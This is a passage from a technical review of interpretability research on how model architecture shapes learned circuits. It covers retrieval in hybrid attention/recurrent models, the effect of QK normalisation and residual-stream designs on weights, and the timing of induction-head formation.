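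To settle the question, researchers would have to train models that differ only in how many query heads share each key-value head, with several random starts for each version. Sharing removes parameters, so they would need to add some elsewhere, for example with wider MLPs, and check that the losses match. They would then need to silence query heads individually in every model, and also remove equally large groups of heads from the standard model, since a group of six may look like a bottleneck in any transformer. Models the size of those Qiao and colleagues trained would probably be large enough for the induction test, but factual recall might need bigger ones.

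## How do hybrid models divide the work between attention and recurrence?

In the hybrids whose internals researchers have studied, attention does most of the retrieval, and recurrent layers (which keep a fixed-size state, such as Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) supply the query that attention uses. An influential early result seemed to show that the recurrent layers play no part in retrieval.

Hybrid models are a natural way to test how architecture affects circuits, because both kinds of layer train together on the same text under the same loss, whereas two separate models may differ in data, tokenizer or tuning. If one kind of layer ends up doing a task, it probably learns that task more easily. A layer's position is still a confound, because the developer fixes it in advance. In Qwen3.5, for instance, three recurrent layers come before every attention layer, so the first layer is always recurrent.

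### The claim that only attention retrieves

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested whether three hybrid models, two sizes of RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6, could find a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of essays. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, accuracy fell to 0%, and repeating the text and the question in the prompt did not help. When they kept only the 15% or so of Jamba's heads with the most concentrated attention, it still retrieved almost perfectly, and its MMLU score fell by only six points, compared with about 42 when they removed all the heads. The 15% is approximate because the paper is inconsistent about whether Jamba's retrieval collapses at four or six of 32 heads. Michalak and Abreu concluded that the recurrent layers "contribute nothing" to retrieval.

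That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which removed attention but never the recurrent layers. The recurrent layers could be building the query for the lookup, and removing attention would ruin the answer even if they built it perfectly. Michalak and Abreu also acknowledge that zeroing heads distorts everything later layers receive. Their less disruptive test is more convincing. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, they hid only the target sentence from attention, and only while the model wrote its answer. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7%, so the recurrent memory could not supply the sentence by itself.

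*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the effect of removing each type of layer separately from Qwen3.5-0.8B. MMLU accuracy fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without the 18 recurrent layers and to 21.4% without the six attention layers, where chance is 25%. But removing the same number of random layers hurt performance about as much, on average, across five benchmarks, so these results mostly show that removing so many layers breaks the model and do not settle how the two types divide the work.

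### Gather heads and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes two attention heads that work together to answer multiple-choice questions. A gather head condenses each option into the line break at its end. At the word "Answer:", a later aggregate head attends to the line break of the correct option and retrieves its letter. Bick and colleagues cut the transformer Llama-3.1-8B down to 18 layers, with the gather head in the second-to-last layer and the aggregate head in the last, and it still scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either head lowered the score to chance.

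Pure Mamba models learned the same two steps, but they needed more heads, and those heads spread attention over neighbouring tokens. The cut-down Llama needed only one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, attention performs the aggregate step. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the final position only, so the heads could still gather information earlier in the prompt. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of stored knowledge stayed at about 70%. This is better evidence than wholesale removal because the damage is so specific. They also tested a Mamba-2 model whose layers had each been trained to imitate a layer of Llama. Restoring only the original attention layer with the strongest aggregate heads raised the model's MMLU accuracy from 33% to 50%. Restoring most other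 layers instead made little difference or lowered the score.

Attention seems to learn the aggregate step more easily. But an aggregate head needs a query, and these experiments do not trace where that query comes from.

### A recurrent block that builds the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) traces the query in two hybrid families, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and a question about the value of one key. If the key is mango, the reply already begins "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood".

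Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, each followed by an attention layer. When Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after successive layers, retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer that they call the reader. They then tested each recurrent block in two ways:

- **Removal** is an ablation that sets the block's recurrent output to zero at every position and leaves the MLPs in place.
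- **Transplantation** is activation patching of the block's output at the final position, between two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. If the model now answers the other prompt's question, that output determines what the model retrieves.

| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|
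| None (intact model) | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| First block (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block before the reader (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Zeng and colleagues call the first block Encode, because it preserves the identity of each token in a form that later layers can use. When they replaced it with a linear map that treats every token separately, accuracy on the retrieval task stayed at 1.00, although perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Such a map cannot move information between tokens, so retrieval in this task does not depend on the block's recurrence. The block may matter mainly because it comes first. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained hybrids with Mamba first and with attention first, and in both cases removing whichever kind of layer came first did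 the most harm.

The block before the reader, which Zeng and colleagues call Address, builds the reader's query. In the intact model, the right entry gets about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. When they recomputed the reader's attention with a query from a run without the Address block, the ratio fell to about 4, and the reader favoured the right entry in only about half the prompts. When they instead took the keys from that run, the ratio was still about 120, and the reader always favoured the right entry.

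The Address block's recurrent memory holds the key that the question asks about. Copying this memory from one prompt to another just before the last token redirected 99% of answers, while copying the memory of the first block or of the block before Address redirected none. Copying the Address block's output between prompts also worked when Zeng and colleagues reworded the prompts, succeeding 97% to 99% of the time across three formats.

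In all of these prompts, however, the key appears again two or three tokens before the answer, so the experiments do not show that the recurrent layers can carry a key over a long distance. They also cannot separate the effect of a layer's type from the effect of its position. The key has to reach the final position before the reader acts, and in Qwen3.5 the layers just before any reader are always recurrent. An attention layer in the same place might also learn to move the key there.

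### Why removal was misleading

The Address block influences which answer the model gives, but removal alone would not show this, because accuracy stayed at 1.00 without it. With the block removed, the reader almost stopped attending to the right entry, but attention layers 23 and 27 found the answer using a weaker signal about the key from later recurrent blocks. Removal halved the model's preference for the right value over a wrong one, from 23.8 to 11.6 logits, but not by enough to change its answers. When the Address block is present, its stronger signal dominates and all three attention layers follow it, so a transplant redirects the answer.

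As with backup heads in transformers, removing a block can fail to reveal its role, and whether this happens depends on the model. Removing the Address block from Granite 4.0-1B reduced accuracy to zero. Qwen3.5-27B spreads the same job over five blocks, and removing all five left accuracy at 1.00, but transplanting them together redirected 98% of answers. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, removing the Address blocks reduced accuracy to 0.34.

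### Moving a block from one model family to another

Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2, and different companies trained them. Zeng and colleagues replaced one model's Address block with the other's. The two models represent tokens differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between the representations, without changing either model's weights.

| Donor → receiving model | Accuracy, block removed | Accuracy, donor's block with its recurrent output zeroed | Accuracy, donor's full block |
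|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The middle column shows that the fitted maps and the donor's MLPs cannot do the job without the recurrent computation. Since either recurrent rule can do it, the layout of the layers seems to matter more than the particular rule. The weak result in the last row fits this reading. Granite 4.0-7B uses two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, and Zeng and colleagues had to run the two back to back in Qwen, which has a different layout. (They also cut Qwen off after layer 19 to prevent later layers from compensating, so its intact score was only 0.75.)

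Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are similar, though. Both store associations in a matrix and read them out with a query, so the swap tests a small change in the update rule on one easy task. A harder test would use RecurrentGemma, whose memory is a vector that doesn't store such associations, or an attention layer from an ordinary transformer.

### When the model has to work out the key

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied a task in which the key does not appear in the question. For example, a model is told that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. When asked where the ball is, it has to work out "Alice" before it can look up "garden". The hybrids in *Physics of Language Models* failed at such two-hop questions, but Kale and colleagues analysed only models that answered at least 60% of the prompts correctly.

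They copied the state at the final position from one story into another, at each layer in turn. Suppose Alice is in the office in the first story. In the second she is in the garden, and Bob is in the kitchen, on the line that Alice's fact occupied in the first. The place that gains probability shows what the copied state contained:

- "Office" means it already carried the answer.
- "Garden" means it carried the key, Alice.
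- "Kitchen" means it carried a position in the list.

In all twelve models, including ordinary transformers, the effect of the key peaked just before an attention layer and fell across it, while the effect of the answer rose. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention produced 95% of that rise on one task and 86% on another, although only four of its 28 token-mixing layers are attention layers. Swapping the outputs of recurrent layers before this step moved part of the lookup from one person to another, which agrees with Zeng and colleagues' account that recurrent layers bring the key and attention uses it. The evidence is less clear about which recurrent layers matter, because swapping comparison layers in Nemotron-H created almost as much of the new lookup but did not remove the old one.

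Kale and colleagues also found lookups that attention could not have performed. In these models, several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. The researchers changed only the memory of those layers, so that it placed Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer "kitchen" by 1.3 to 2.7. The recurrent layers must have looked up Alice in their own memory, which contradicts the claim that only attention retrieves.

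The effect is usually too small to change the model's first choice, because attention has already given the original answer a large lead. It also varies in ways that are hard to explain. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model from which Nvidia pruned and distilled it does not. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappears when the answers are numbers instead of places. RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu tested, does not show it either, so their claim may be true of that model but not of hybrids in general.

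### What else the recurrent memory holds

The recurrent layers also carry information about how to respond. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then kept only attention's stored keys and values or only the recurrent memory before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at exact retrieval with attention's store, and none with the recurrent memory. But the recurrent memory preserved 70–80% of their ability to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language, while attention's store preserved about 1%, even though the models could still name the language when asked.

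Resetting one kind of memory puts a model in an unnatural state, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the context that supplied the attention memory, in the language of the context that supplied the recurrent memory. These results are compatible with a recurrent Address block, because the recurrent layers still processed the question and could have built a query from it.

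### Training can shift the division

The split between attention and recurrence depends partly on how far back attention can reach during training. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained hybrids with 1.4 billion parameters, in which every attention layer used a sliding window and the recurrent layers were xLSTM, another fixed-state design. Perplexity on code was slightly lower with a 2,048-token window than with a 128-token window (2.523 against 2.551, a difference in loss of about 0.011 nats). But the model with the longer window was 16 points less accurate on average at recalling hidden facts. On the simplest test at 131,000 tokens, it scored close to zero, while models with shorter windows scored around 30%.

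Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the long window covered most of the context the model needed during training, so training put little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn long-range recall. Alternating randomly between the two window sizes restored long-range recall, which supports this explanation, and also gave the lowest perplexity, 2.502. So recurrent layers can learn some retrieval when attention cannot do it, and a hybrid can have lower loss but worse recall than another hybrid with the same types of layers.

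Recurrent layers may learn even less when developers add them to a finished transformer. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) converted Mistral-7B into a hybrid with sliding-window and linear attention in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*. The hybrid averaged 65.5% on six benchmarks with both types of attention, 65.6% with only the sliding window, 34.8% with only linear attention and 34.4% with neither.

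Ordinary fine-tuning can reinforce the imbalance in a model that began as a hybrid. Lee, Singh and colleagues (*Balancing Memory Pathways*, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about long texts. Its accuracy was 30.2% normally, 20.2% when information from the text could reach the question only through attention, and 5.1% when only through recurrence. Fine-tuning raised the first two figures to 34.6% and 25.0% but left the third at 5.0%. They then added a training objective that blocked attention to the earlier text, which forced the model to use its recurrent memory. Average accuracy rose by another 3.9 points, and it rose more on long texts than on short ones.

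## What does architecture do to the weights during training?

Architecture affects how large some weights have to become and how much influence each layer has. Attention can be sharp only if the query and key vectors are long enough, and late layers have less effect than early ones when the residual stream adds up every layer's output. A common remedy for the attention problem changes where a model attends but barely changes its loss. There is much less evidence linking any of these changes to a particular circuit.

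Researchers can track several properties of the weights as a model trains:

| Property | What it measures | What it could reveal about circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Overall size of a matrix | Whether a head can attend sharply, or a layer can write strongly into the stream |
| Rank and spectrum | How many independent directions a matrix uses, and how strongly | Whether a head handles one narrow kind of information or many |
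| Sparsity | Share of weights at or near zero | How few connections a computation needs |
| Alignment | How well the directions one head writes match those another head reads | Whether two heads work together, as in induction |
| Degeneracy | How freely the weights can change without changing the loss | When the model's internal structure changes |

Alignment comes closest to identifying a circuit, since the other properties are compatible with many different circuits. In induction, the link between the first head's tag and the second head's keys should be visible in the product of the two heads' matrices.

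### Sharp attention needs long queries and keys

Suppose an induction head has to put 99% of its attention on one of 1,000 tokens, and the other 999 all have the same score. By the same softmax calculation as for table lookups, the right token's score must be higher by ln(99 × 999), or about 11.5. For 100,000 tokens the gap rises to 16.1. The score itself is

score = ‖q‖ · ‖k‖ · cos θ / √d

where ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the query and key, θ is the angle between them and d is the head's dimension. With d = 128, a cosine of 0.5 for the right key and 0 for the others, the two lengths must multiply to about 260, or roughly 16 each. Better alignment helps, but a cosine can't exceed 1. Beyond that, sharper attention requires longer queries and keys. Because a head usually reads a normalised stream, it can lengthen them only by enlarging its query and key weights.

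According to *QUEST* (2026), a long query sharpens one token's attention, while a long key draws more attention from many other tokens and can cause queries to grow. If attention scores become too large, attention collapses onto very few tokens and training can become unstable. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists several remedies, including capping the scores and shrinking the weights whenever scores pass a threshold.

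QK normalisation, the most common remedy, rescales every query and key to length √d and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Without the gains, the score in the example is at most √128, or 11.3. A cosine of 0.5 gives a gap of 5.7, which puts 22% of the attention on the right token. To reach 99%, the product of the query and key gains must grow to about 2, so the growth now happens in the gains instead of the weight matrices.

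This has happened in training runs. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score still rose slowly before levelling off, which the paper attributes to the gains. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data rather than text, reports that the gains in one layer kept growing and were eventually removed. The optimizer matters too. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that one model's scores kept growing under the Muon optimizer when the normalisation treated all of a layer's heads as one long vector. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

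### Nearly equal loss, different attention

In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained standard and QK-normalised transformers at five sizes, using the same data and random seeds. The two had the same validation loss at 760 million parameters (3.16) and 1 billion (3.09), and nearly the same at 7 billion (2.89 and 2.90).

Swapping key lengths between tokens in different texts, while leaving the keys' directions unchanged, tests whether a model uses key length. At 190 million parameters, the swap raised the loss by 0.188 nats in the standard model and by 0.00012 nats in the normalised model. Standard attention evidently learns to store information in key lengths, and normalisation removes nearly all of it. But a model doesn't need this information to predict well, since the normalised model had the lower loss at that size, 4.10 against 4.19.

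At 7 billion parameters, the normalised model's attention distinguished less clearly between a relevant fact and distracting text than the standard model's did. Tao and colleagues measured a contrast of 0.238 for the normalised model and 0.272 for the standard model. With three relevant facts, the scores were almost equal (0.415 and 0.418).

QK normalisation can hurt retrieval more than average loss and benchmark scores suggest. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2025) compared 8-billion-parameter models with and without it. Their validation losses were 1.53 with normalisation and 1.52 without, and their scores on standard benchmarks were within about half a point of each other. But the normalised model scored 7.93 at finding a sentence hidden in 65,000 tokens, while the other scored 9.82. The normalised model attended less to the hidden sentence and more to irrelevant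 text.

Yang and colleagues suggest that normalisation flattens attention by removing differences in vector length. Larger gains could sharpen it again, but all tokens share the same gains, so a head can't easily make attention sharp for one token and diffuse for another.

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues replicated the harm to long-text performance in 26 models with about 7 billion parameters, all trained with the same data, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. Training loss explained only 29% of the variation in long-text scores. QK normalisation did more damage than any other single choice tested. In one comparison, adding it to the Llama 3 design while also moving the layer normalisation lowered the long-text score by 3.8 points.

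Together these studies come close to a matched-loss comparison in which a known architectural change alters both attention and behaviour. They don't establish which circuit changed, because less attention to a hidden sentence could come from a weaker induction head, a weaker tag from an earlier layer, or the same circuit with more noise.

### Why late layers have less effect

The residual stream has its own problem with growth. If n layers each add an update of length 1, and the cosine between any two updates is c, the length of the sum is

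√(n + n(n − 1)c)

Each layer normally reads a normalised copy of the stream, so what matters to later layers is how far an update turns the stream's direction:

| 32 updates of length 1 | Final length | Turn caused by the 2nd update | Turn caused by the 32nd update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated (c = 0) | 5.7 | 45° | 10° |
| Correlated (c = 0.5) | 23 | 30° | 1.8° |

Updates of fixed size can make the stream grow at most in proportion to the number of layers, so this growth is not exponential. Exponential growth requires updates that grow with the stream. If each update adds 10% of the stream's current length in the stream's direction, the stream is 21 times its original length after 32 updates and 446 times after 64. In a pre-norm model, a longer stream does not by itself produce a larger update, because the layer receives only the normalised copy. Later layers would need larger weights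 to produce larger updates, and weight decay counteracts that.

In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found that the residual stream's length grew exponentially when they multiplied each layer's output by the stream's current length. Their final design, NAG, keeps length and direction separate. It removes the part of each update that points along the stream, so the rest changes only the stream's direction, by an amount the model learns to control.

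In a comparison of NAG with ordinary transformers of 18 to 40 layers, the ordinary residual stream vectors were up to 120 times as long as NAG's. This ratio does not measure how fast either stream grows with depth. The total angle through which the stream turned rose roughly in proportion to depth with NAG, but more slowly without it. In the ordinary transformers, the lengths of vectors pointing in similar directions still commonly varied by 20–30% around the average, so the same update would turn some tokens' vectors more than others.

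NAG also moved the average weight in the first matrix of the MLPs closer to zero and reduced the largest weight from 19.9 to 13.8 times the typical size. The largest weight in the second matrix barely changed. Heads also attended less to the first token. This is direct evidence that the residual design affects the weights, but NAG had lower loss at every depth and combines several changes, so the comparison can't isolate which of them mattered.

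*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead divides the summed updates by the square root of their number. In the example, this gives a stream of length 1 if the updates are uncorrelated and about 4 if their cosine is 0.5. The division keeps the stream's length manageable but doesn't change its direction, so the 32nd update still turns the stream by the same angle as it would without the division.

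Attention Residuals replace the sum with a weighted average, as *Depth Memory* (2026) explains:

a_l = Σ_{i<l} α_{l,i} · v_i

Here v_i is the output of an earlier layer, and a softmax sets the weights α, which add up to 1. A late layer can therefore read mostly from one earlier layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that needs fewer resources because it first adds up outputs within groups of four transformer blocks. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that averages running totals, which become more alike with depth. It reports that the largest weight falls to about 0.2 in deep layers, making the weights almost uniform. Using the separate contributions instead kept the largest weight near 0.6.

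These designs could matter for induction. A plain sum obscures the first head's tag with everything the layers in between have added, while a weighted average could recover it. Patching could test this prediction.

### When circuits form

Final weights don't show the order in which a model learned things. One way to follow the process is the local learning coefficient, which measures degeneracy. Near a minimum of the loss, consider all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

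V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. For one weight w with loss w², the settings within ε span a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ = 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss at all adds nothing. A lower coefficient means more freedom to change the weights.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They used its peaks and troughs to divide training into stages, then examined what the model learned in each:

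| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow another |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Induction (early part) |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction (later part) |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | – |

The two induction stages account for only 13% of the total fall in loss, yet the coefficient marks where they begin and end. Other random seeds gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the coefficient is a single number for the whole model. It can show that something changed, but researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out what changed.

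Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared timing across three larger models, two ordinary transformers (Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B) and OLMoE, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs. Besides induction heads, Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that send much of their attention to the first token whatever the text says. Softmax forces every head to attend somewhere, so a sink may be a harmless place to look when a head has nothing to contribute. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first saved copy that reached each milestone:

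| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Induction heads appeared well before most sinks did, so the two are separate events. Xu also contrasts a sudden jump in OLMo, from 7% to 70% of heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens, with a gradual rise in OLMoE, and attributes the difference to architecture. This is less convincing, because the number of training tokens more than doubled between those two OLMo measurements, with no measurements in between, and OLMoE went from 3.5% to 42% between 20 and 104 billion tokens. OLMoE also uses QK normalisation, which OLMo 1B does not, and Yang and colleagues found weaker sinks with it.

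Which heads acted as induction heads changed during training. Of all the heads in either the first set to appear or the final set, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end. The circuits are small, usually three to six heads, so replacing one head changes the overlap a lot. Even so, a model can keep the ability while the heads responsible for it change, and researchers who compare two architectures at a single point in training could mistake this turnover for a difference between designs.

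### Which circuit wins

Xu identified heads by their attention patterns. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked with the weights directly. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a broad class of lookup tasks keeps the weights within a small set of meaningful directions. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs, 28 numbers describe the query-key products and the output matrix. Four of them do most of the work:

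- α measures how strongly the first head attends to the previous token.
- β measures how strongly the second head matches the current token against the tags that the first head wrote.
- γ measures how strongly the output uses the token that the second head retrieved.
- δ measures how strongly the output recalls the current token's usual partner from memory.

The first three make up induction, and δ is plain memorisation. Memorisation takes only one change to the weights, so it develops first. It then slows induction down by answering the easy examples, which no longer provide a training signal. The signal for induction shrinks by the factor

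r + (1 − r)v

where r is the share of rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner in the text. If both are 10%, induction receives only 19% of the signal it would get without memorisation. Repeating the relevant pair in the context strengthens the signal again.

A three-layer model can form an induction circuit in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. With the same data and architecture, any of the three could form, depending on the initial weights. Which one formed did not depend only on which circuit had the largest initial weights. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large initial value in part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3, apparently because the latter inhibited the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

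In this setting, architecture determines which circuits are available, the data determine how strongly training favours induction over memorisation, and the random initial weights can determine where induction forms. The theory assumes fixed output-value matrices and orthogonal token vectors. Musat and colleagues prove that weights that start within the special directions stay there, but show only by experiment that ordinary random weights move toward those directions.

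### Large weights that belong to no circuit

Reading circuits from weights is harder in a model trained on real text, because the model has more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. When training strengthens a useful connection, it also creates or strengthens others that serve no purpose, called interference weights.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, found clear examples of interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate the roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For the token "IN", the strongest direct connection to an output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection exists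 because both tokens share a 256-dimensional stream with thousands of others.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Suppose a connection adds 1 to a token's logit. If the token had a probability of one in a million, that rises to less than three in a million, so the connection is ineffective however large it looks. If the probability was 30%, it rises to 54%. The connection is then effective, but it lowers the loss when the token is right and raises it when another token is right.

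Almost all of the most effective connections were helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. A connection's size was a much poorer guide to whether it helped. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Some of them may still be useful, since lacking a lookup skill also raised the loss by 0.01 nats in the earlier example about average loss.

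Interference probably depends on architecture, because a wider residual stream gives features more room, but Turner and colleagues studied only one model. Their result also makes alignment harder to interpret, since two heads whose matrices line up may form a circuit or may overlap by accident and never affect the output.

### The experiment that is still missing

Few studies track the weights of different architectures to the same loss and connect a difference in the weights to a named circuit. Tao et al. and Bertsch et al. use well-controlled models, but they mainly compare attention and performance. Hoogland et al. and Musat et al. track induction as it forms, but not across competing architectures at matched loss.

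A good first test would be to train small transformers with and without QK normalisation from several random initialisations, save checkpoints often, and compare those with matching losses. At each matched loss, researchers could measure the lengths of the queries and keys and, as β does, how well the first head's output aligns with the second head's keys. Patching would then show whether the aligned heads perform induction, and restoring the differences in key length that normalisation removes would test whether it had weakened those heads.

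## How much is due to data, optimizer or the way circuits are measured?

Training data affects ordinary benchmark results much more than architecture does, and a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text develop many of the same internal features. These findings are the best evidence that architecture matters little, but most of that evidence comes from tests that would not detect a difference in circuits. Initial weights and optimizers can also change the solution a network learns, and the usual methods for identifying circuits can find many different ones in a single network.

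### Data and benchmark losses

Mayilvahanan and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, comparing each one's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training corpus shifted this relationship far more than switching from Llama to Mamba did. Their work supports the idea that equal loss on the same data means equal capabilities.

They also compared individual Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training. Each pair had the same loss on held-out text from its own corpus:

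| Training corpus | Loss on that corpus, both models | Average benchmark loss, Mamba | Average benchmark loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the corpus shifted the average benchmark loss by up to 0.87, compared with at most 0.16 for changing the architecture. The architectures differed more on some individual benchmarks. For example, with FineWeb-Edu as the corpus, the loss on ARC-Easy was 5.27 for Mamba and 5.73 for Llama.

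These comparisons do match architectures on loss, but their benchmarks are short questions about knowledge and common sense, which rarely require a model to find something in a long prompt. When the task was to recall a birth year from a long prompt, Allen-Zhu's 8B transformer beat Gated DeltaNet by 30 points at nearly equal loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, but they leave open whether the models are also similar internally.

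### The order of learning

Models also tend to learn things in a similar order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen et al., 2021) tested whether models gave a correct sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a grammatical error, for 67 kinds of error. When two sizes of GPT-2 had equal perplexity, their accuracies across the 67 kinds were correlated above 0.9.

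Those two models share an architecture, and the evidence across architectures was weaker. Transformer-XL, a transformer with an added memory, showed a similar trend, but it used a different vocabulary, so it couldn't be compared with the others at equal perplexity. Fully trained models of other designs had correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with the small GPT-2, which was more similar to an LSTM than to the largest GPT-2. A model that counts five-word sequences had a different pattern of strengths, so the test can detect some differences in inductive bias, but it can't detect differences in circuits. Choshen and colleagues note that models with similar behaviour may have completely different activations.

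*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) makes a better-controlled comparison. It trained small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds for each architecture. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' log-probabilities for a set of test words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. All the models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences.

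The test is less informative about lookup because its words came from single sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excludes nearly all names. Induction is especially useful for completing a name that appeared earlier in a text, so the test omits many cases where different lookup circuits would produce different predictions.

The most recent version of the idea is the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that skills emerge in a stable order and that combined skills emerge after their parts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested it with 91 short tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural, or translating and then capitalising it. They recorded when each of ten models first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs, although the models had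 different training data. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. Agreement between models was much weaker when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed 80% threshold with one relative to each model's best score.

All ten models are transformers, so this result can't show whether fixed-state models learn in the same order. A useful extension would add Mamba and a task that requires copying long strings, which Jelassi and colleagues found much harder for Mamba to learn than for transformers. Even models with different circuits could learn tasks in the same order if some tasks are harder or occur less often in text.

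### Similar features in Mamba and a transformer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the internal features of Pythia-160M with those of a 130-million-parameter Mamba that had the same tokenizer and training corpus. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, here with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they searched Mamba for the feature whose activity over a million tokens was most strongly correlated with it.

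When Wang and colleagues searched Mamba for the closest match to each Pythia feature, the best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 when they searched a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed, and only 0.81 when they trained new autoencoders on the original Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by just 0.02 more than changing the seed, and much of the remaining mismatch came from the autoencoders. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba, which has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidate features, but the researchers report that searching in the other direction led to the same conclusion.

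The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to one punctuation mark, which any model trained on the same text would probably need. More complex features usually had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. More importantly, two models could both represent "the next token is probably 3" but use different circuits to find the 3.

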